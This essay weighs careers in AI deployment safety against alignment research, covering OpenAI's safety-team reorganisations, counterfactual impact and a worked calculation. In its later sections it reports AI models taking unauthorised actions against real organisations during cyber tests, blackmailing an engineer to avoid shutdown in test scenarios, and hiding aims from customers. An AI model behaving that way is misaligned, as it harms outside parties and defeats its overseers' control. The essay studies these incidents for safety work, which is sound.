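The gap may exist because monitoring a run mostly means comparing measurements with expected values, while serving code must be fast, correct and compatible with the systems around it. Much of deployment safety is the second, harder kind of work. The software error behind the apparent jailbreak of Anthropic's classifiers was in this sort of code. Engineers who can find such errors have a scarce skill for now. But success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, so the 25% figure is a poor basis for planning a twenty-year career.

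Judgement about what to build looks safer than the ability to build it. Even when an AI agent can complete a task, people must decide whether it was the right task. They must also decide whether a borderline answer about fireworks is acceptable, or whether an experiment on deception actually measured deception. This favours experienced people in both careers. Routine work is more exposed to automation, including the simple internal tools and repeat experiments that junior staff have traditionally learned from.

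Companies are already spending heavily on this substitution. Some researchers at OpenAI use up to $23,000 of agent computing a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), though OpenAI maintains that humans are still central to AI development. A $500,000 salary is about $2,000 per working day, so at the extreme the agents cost more than ten times as much as the person directing them. An employer spending this much has good reason to pay well for someone who directs agents wisely, and less reason to hire that person an assistant. The agents also need supervision, which creates work in both fields. OpenAI's oversight teams, for example, build monitors.

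### Job security after the reorganisations at OpenAI

OpenAI has reorganised its safety work so often that people who take a safety job there can't be confident of staying in the same team. The table lists the main changes since 2024, and The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* covers several of them.

| Team | What OpenAI did | What happened to its leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Dissolved it in May 2024 | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike had already left |
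| AGI Readiness | Closed it in October 2024 | Miles Brundage resigned |
| Mission Alignment | Disbanded it in February 2026, after 16 months | Joshua Achiam became "chief futurist", then resigned in July |
| Safety Systems | Put it under the head of alignment in July 2026 | Johannes Heidecke left and Saachi Jain took over |
| Preparedness | Split it up in July 2026, according to the Financial Times; OpenAI denies disbanding it | Dylan Scandinaro moved to another safety role |

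Heidecke had run Safety Systems since succeeding Weng in 2024, and his work ranged from rule-based rewards to tests for dangerous capabilities. In July 2026 WIRED reported that he was leaving after a reorganisation. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, had told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Jain was to be interim head of Safety Systems under her. By 18 August an OpenAI spokesperson was calling Jain "our head of safety". Weng did not take the job back when she rejoined OpenAI to work on self-improving AI. Ramesh (2026), in *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines to rejoin OpenAI amid health struggles*, presents her return as a move from start-up pressure to a more structured workplace.

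Chen's reason for the merger was that safety staff should take part earlier and more directly in decisions about models and launches. He also told staff that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them at shorter intervals, which increased the demands on safety. His argument for earlier involvement has some merit, because safety engineers who first see a model just before its release have little time to fix anything that requires retraining.

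Critics reply that a safety team inside a research organisation has less independence and less power to delay a product. According to the newsletter article *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, the safety teams now report to Glaese, who reports to Chen. Chen is therefore responsible for producing new models and also oversees the people who might object to them. OpenAI did slow its next model in August, after finding that the model's hacking ability had reached a critical threshold, so the company can still hold back after the merger. But that one decision doesn't show how the arrangement will work when a delay is more costly or the danger less clear.

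The dispute over Preparedness is partly about what counts as closing a team. OpenAI says its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Jain. The Financial Times likewise described senior staff handling separate subjects, and The Next Web found no sign that anyone had lost a job. The leadership was already unstable. In 2025 Joaquin Quiñonero Candela stepped down as head of Preparedness and became an intern on an OpenAI healthcare team, according to the newsletter Obsolete. Scandinaro, whom OpenAI hired from Anthropic in February 2026, held the post for about five months before moving to work on the implications of self-improving AI.

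Other safety leaders left OpenAI altogether. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* names Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who had been at the company for less than a year, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 launches, resigned in the autumn. He argued in The Atlantic that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

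Most of these people resigned or changed jobs rather than being dismissed. The clearest report of dismissals is that OpenAI fired three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information. The Wall Street Journal broke that story, and *OpenAI Safety Head David Robinson Resigns* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, repeats it. Leaders' departures are a poor guide to the risk for ordinary staff, since reporters seldom count the engineers who stay.

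Even so, deployment safety work seems harder for a company to abandon. Shah told Wiblin that Google DeepMind tests for present-day harms, such as help with writing a suicide note, before every launch, and will hold a model back if the results are bad enough. By contrast, he said the company hadn't needed to have an AGI safety team and funds one because it cares. A team that depends on its employer's goodwill is more vulnerable when priorities change, as Superalignment's staff discovered. Leike said on leaving that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and in August Fortune (2024) reported an exodus of OpenAI's AGI safety researchers. OpenAI said then that it was proud of its safety record.

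That contrast has weakened in 2026. Misaligned agents have caused damage that customers and regulators can see, so companies now have commercial reasons to pay for alignment work. In the July merger, the head of alignment gained control of deployment safety. Axios, citing WIRED, reports that the alignment teams working on OpenAI's most powerful models were also going through their own messy reorganisation.

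Being able to change employers may matter more to an individual than whether their team survives. Leike now leads alignment work at Anthropic, where Vallone reports to him, and Scandinaro moved from Anthropic to OpenAI. Several companies hire researchers and machine-learning engineers from either field. Software engineers can also find work outside AI, though perhaps at lower pay, while a specialist in one company's usage policies has fewer obvious employers.

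## Which career does more to reduce harm

The usual case for choosing alignment research has three premises. Future misaligned systems could do the gravest harm. Companies already have commercial reasons to make their products safe, so one more deployment safety engineer changes little. And safety work on current models may not help with later ones.

A 2025 discussion on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, applied these premises to a real job. Dave Orr, who had just left Google DeepMind to lead Anthropic's Safeguards team, recruited machine-learning specialists in *Come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*. They would try to stop people from using Claude for harms such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, without blocking legitimate biology or security work.

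One commenter replied that most people who could do this job could do something better, such as averting risks from misalignment. The commenter thought misuse was less dangerous than misalignment and much more likely to be solved, or at least to have a cheap solution. Anthropic's safeguards would also prevent only a small share of misuse, because an attacker could use another company's model, an open-weight model or a stolen one.

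Orr agreed that alignment was "super important" but argued that good safeguards at Anthropic push other companies to improve theirs. He said that Anthropic's work had influenced him while he was at Google DeepMind. According to another comment in the thread, the main reason to work on safeguards is that the work might also reduce the risk from misalignment.

### How severe the harms could be

When a jailbreak gets past a filter, engineers can usually fix the filter and try again. Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, points out that nobody would get a second try after a full loss of control over AI systems. Developers also can't safely test how an AI would behave if it really had the chance to take control, because the test would have to give it that chance.

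Good behaviour in today's models offers only limited reassurance. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about future ones. He thinks developers have so far faced only the easy version of the problem.

Misuse can be catastrophic too. In their account of Google DeepMind's approach to AGI safety, Krakovna, Varma and colleagues (2025) include both misuse and misalignment among the risks that could significantly harm humanity. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* lists the three catastrophic threats covered in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) as misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and the production of chemical and biological weapons. Severity is therefore a good reason to choose alignment research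 over catching people who write fake bank letters, but a weaker reason to choose it over the job Orr was advertising.

Even if alignment research succeeded, models would still need safeguards, because a model that faithfully did whatever its user intended would also help a terrorist.

In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, the institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, argues that Anthropic has always paid too much attention to possible catastrophes and too little to harm from current AI. People have already used Claude for fraud, for attempts to create malware and for stealing Mexican government data, whereas nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability of losing control of AI. Someone who gives little weight to speculative risks could reasonably choose deployment safety for this reason alone.

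The best outside evidence on the present danger comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

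If METR is right, neither career has yet done much to prevent this kind of catastrophe, and both will matter more as models improve, perhaps soon. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also agrees that catastrophic risk was low in July, but says the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automated research.

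### Who would do the work otherwise

A person's counterfactual impact is the difference they make compared with what would have happened if someone else, or nobody, had done the job. It can be small even when the job is important. Companies have a reason to pay for deployment safety, because a chatbot that helps criminals or insults customers is bad for business. *Help wanted* (Axios, July 2026) reported that Anthropic was recruiting specialists in particular kinds of misuse, at salaries in the mid to upper $200,000s. If one candidate turned down such a post, Anthropic would probably hire another.

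Long-term alignment research has less commercial support. Farquhar and Shah say that plausibly nobody else would have done much of their team's work at Google DeepMind. They were recruiting when they wrote this, but other evidence supports them. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team within a year of announcing it. Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on a long-term programme to fully understand models' internal workings. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that over the previous year the team had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. So alignment research on current models is becoming less neglected, while the long-term work may be losing people.

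Customers can push a company to fix only the problems they notice. In a forum exchange involving the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, one participant argued that an advanced, misaligned model could behave well in everyday use while hiding its real aims, so customers would have little to complain about. Another replied that customers would presumably still be somewhat worried.

Companies also have weak commercial incentives to prevent some kinds of misuse. Most victims of a biological attack would not be Anthropic's customers, and the company would suffer only a fraction of the harm. Its customers do notice when a model refuses harmless requests, and classifiers use computing power that the company could sell. An engineer who makes a weapons classifier more accurate and reduces the computing power it needs may therefore determine whether the company keeps it running at full strength.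 This work is harder to replace than the commercial argument suggests, but the same isn't true of stopping a chatbot from swearing at customers.

Another reason the LessWrong critic expected little from one more safeguards engineer was that better safeguards at Anthropic wouldn't improve those at other companies. Someone in the thread asked whether Anthropic would keep publishing its safeguards research, since other companies could then copy it, and the reply was "We certainly plan to!" The prediction that other companies could use the research has held up fairly well. For instance, Anthropic published its probe method, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI now use similar ones.

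Influence on other companies does not prevent misuse of models that attackers can download. The critic estimated that open-weight models were about 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones in 2025. If that is right, safeguards on closed models mostly delay misuse. The delay helps if other people use it well, for instance by fixing software flaws before attackers have a model that can find them, but the safeguards engineer can't control whether they do.

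### Whether work on current models carries over

The commenter who defended safeguards work for its effect on misalignment argued that engineers might reuse its technical methods and that it might make protections against misalignment politically easier to introduce. The commenter found it reasonable to think that this benefit could match that of somewhat thoughtful work on Anthropic's alignment science team, especially if the engineer chose projects with this in mind. But the commenter still advised people worried about misalignment to join the alignment team by default.

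Monitoring is the most promising candidate for such transfer. Anthropic set up its Safeguards Research Team to develop monitoring for both misuse and misalignment. A 2025 essay on Anthropic's alignment blog argues for many largely independent defences, including monitoring after release, to catch a misaligned model early enough to correct it. A commenter on *Six thoughts on AI safety* thought misuse by ordinary customers was a tiny fraction of the total risk, but still valued detection highly because catching an AI scheming might change how organisations behave.

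The incidents of 2026 tested these methods in practice. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July also hacked four other services. Because no customer was involved, banning accounts could not have prevented the harm. OpenAI says it had previously monitored only its "highest risk workloads" closely.

Anthropic's models did similar things while running with reduced safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. As is standard in such tests, they ran without the cyber safeguards that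 Anthropic adds before release. The UK AI Security Institute also switched these safeguards off when it tested Claude Mythos 5, and it deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identifies three causes: a failure of operational security and two alignment problems (motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task). Preventing a repeat therefore needs both kinds of work. The response drew heavily on deployment safety methods. To look for more cases, Anthropic ran a simple scan over about 481 million transcripts, then had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. Misuse teams screen customer traffic in much the same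 way. OpenAI's new monitors are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and staff must pause the training run or test if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30.

The main evidence against transfer is Farquhar and Shah's forecast that much work on current systems won't carry over to future ones. But they think this forecast made their team late to some opportunities, including work inspired by the persona selection model, roughly the idea that a language model learns many characters from its training text and later training selects among them. Ignoring current systems can therefore make a team late to useful work, even if its whole purpose is to prepare for future ones.

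Anthropic has tested generalisation directly, though on a smaller scale. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines fictional scenarios in which an AI agent can reach its goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the model had behaved well reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the training examples also gave ethical reasons for the good behaviour, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more data to about 1%.

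Training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. This is worse than an obvious failure, because a developer who looked only at the test would think the problem was solved.

Broader training worked better. The team wrote conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice, so the model has nothing to gain by cheating. About 3 million tokens of these conversations improved the test score as much as 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test, and the model trained on them also did better on an audit. Another experiment cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by training on stories about well-behaved AIs and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave.

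The study also contains evidence about ordinary deployment safety training. Nearly all of Claude 4's harmlessness training consisted of chats, and it didn't carry over to agents. But when the team added descriptions of tools to those chats, without changing the users' requests, misbehaviour by agents fell substantially. Training designed for a chatbot can apparently help align an agent if engineers make it varied enough. Kutasov and colleagues still think it makes sense to train directly against a narrow problem such as a particular jailbreak. An engineer who spends years on such fixes will protect users but probably learn little that helps with misalignment.

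These results come from older Claude models and can't show how well any training would carry over to much more capable systems. Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Orr has noted that many findings from small models fail to hold in large ones. Poor transfer therefore counts against much alignment research as well as safeguards work, so someone choosing between two jobs should compare the actual projects.

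### Whether to work at a frontier company at all

Some people think both careers do harm at the companies building the most capable AI. Remmelt Ellen, in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, argues that safety techniques help companies turn more powerful systems into products, and that research on dangerous capabilities can give other people ideas for building them. Ellen adds that safety teams make a company look responsible, which helps it recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and win customers, and that managers under competitive pressure can move safety staff to work they didn't agree to do.

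A commenter replied that if a safety-minded person refuses the job, a less skilled and less motivated one will take it, and the company will get almost as much good publicity. Ellen answered that this treats the choice as purely individual. If organisations such as 80,000 Hours stopped recommending these jobs, a whole community might withdraw its approval, which could have an effect that one person's refusal would not. Both could be right, because a boycott might work if thousands joined but be pointless for one person acting alone.

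80,000 Hours accepts part of the objection in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, last substantially updated in August 2024), warning that the overwhelming majority of jobs at frontier AI companies probably speed up the development of dangerous systems. It considers jobs aimed directly at reducing catastrophic risk less likely to do this and often beneficial overall, but even these can backfire. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback made models easier to control, but it also made them more useful and arguably accelerated the whole field. The charity advises people to keep reassessing whether their work is harmful and to be willing to leave, though it admits that high pay can make this difficult.

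Part of that advice is outdated. In 2024, 80,000 Hours said that people generally saw post-training as less likely to accelerate progress than building larger models. Companies now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, to make models more capable. A deployment safety researcher who improves reinforcement learning methods could therefore accelerate progress more than the guide implies.

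The objection is a bigger problem for deployment safety as a career, because most of its jobs are inside the companies. Alignment researchers who find Ellen persuasive can move to a university or nonprofit, though they may lose access to the best models. Carlsmith went the other way in late 2025, leaving the grant-maker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic because he thought it might be the best place for him to help and wanted to find out.

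### A hypothetical calculation

A small calculation shows how these considerations combine. All the numbers are invented. Suppose a year of average alignment work prevents 100 points of expected harm, while a year of average safeguards work prevents 20 points of misuse. The safeguards work also yields a fraction t of the benefit of alignment work, through transfer. A person's counterfactual impact in each job is then:

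alignment = a × 100

safeguards = s × (20 + 100t)

a and s measure personal fit, which is how much more the person would achieve in each job than whoever would otherwise get it, as a share of an average year's work. The first person in the table would beat the next candidate by 20% in either job. The second is a strong engineer who would beat the next candidate by 30% in safeguards but only 10% in alignment.

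| Person | Transfer (t) | Alignment job | Safeguards job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally suited to both | 10% | 20 | 6 |
| Equally suited to both | 50% | 20 | 14 |
| Equally suited to both | 90% | 20 | 22 |
| Stronger in safeguards | 10% | 10 | 9 |
| Stronger in safeguards | 50% | 10 | 21 |
| Stronger in safeguards | 90% | 10 | 33 |

Alignment is the better choice for the person who is equally good at both unless transfer exceeds 80%, but for the engineer, safeguards work is better once transfer passes about 13%. The two could therefore be right to choose different careers even if they agreed on every question about AI risk.

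The assumption about severity matters just as much. Someone who shares Khlaaf's priorities might think a year of safeguards work would prevent 100 points of misuse instead of 20, in which case the first person should choose safeguards at any positive level of transfer. Ellen's objection would lower the value of both jobs. If each added 15 points of harm by speeding up the race, the engineer would do net harm in either job at 10% transfer, but would still prevent a net 6 points in safeguards at 50%.

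All these figures assume that somebody else would fill the post. If the alignment job would otherwise stay empty, the engineer contributes the whole year's work there, worth 110 points instead of 10, and the alignment job prevents more harm at every level of transfer in the table. If only the safeguards job would stay empty, the engineer prevents 39 points there even at 10% transfer, compared with 10 in alignment. 80,000 Hours thinks replaceability is usually too hard to model to be an important factor, but a candidate can ask how long a post has been open and what will happen to the work if nobody takes it.
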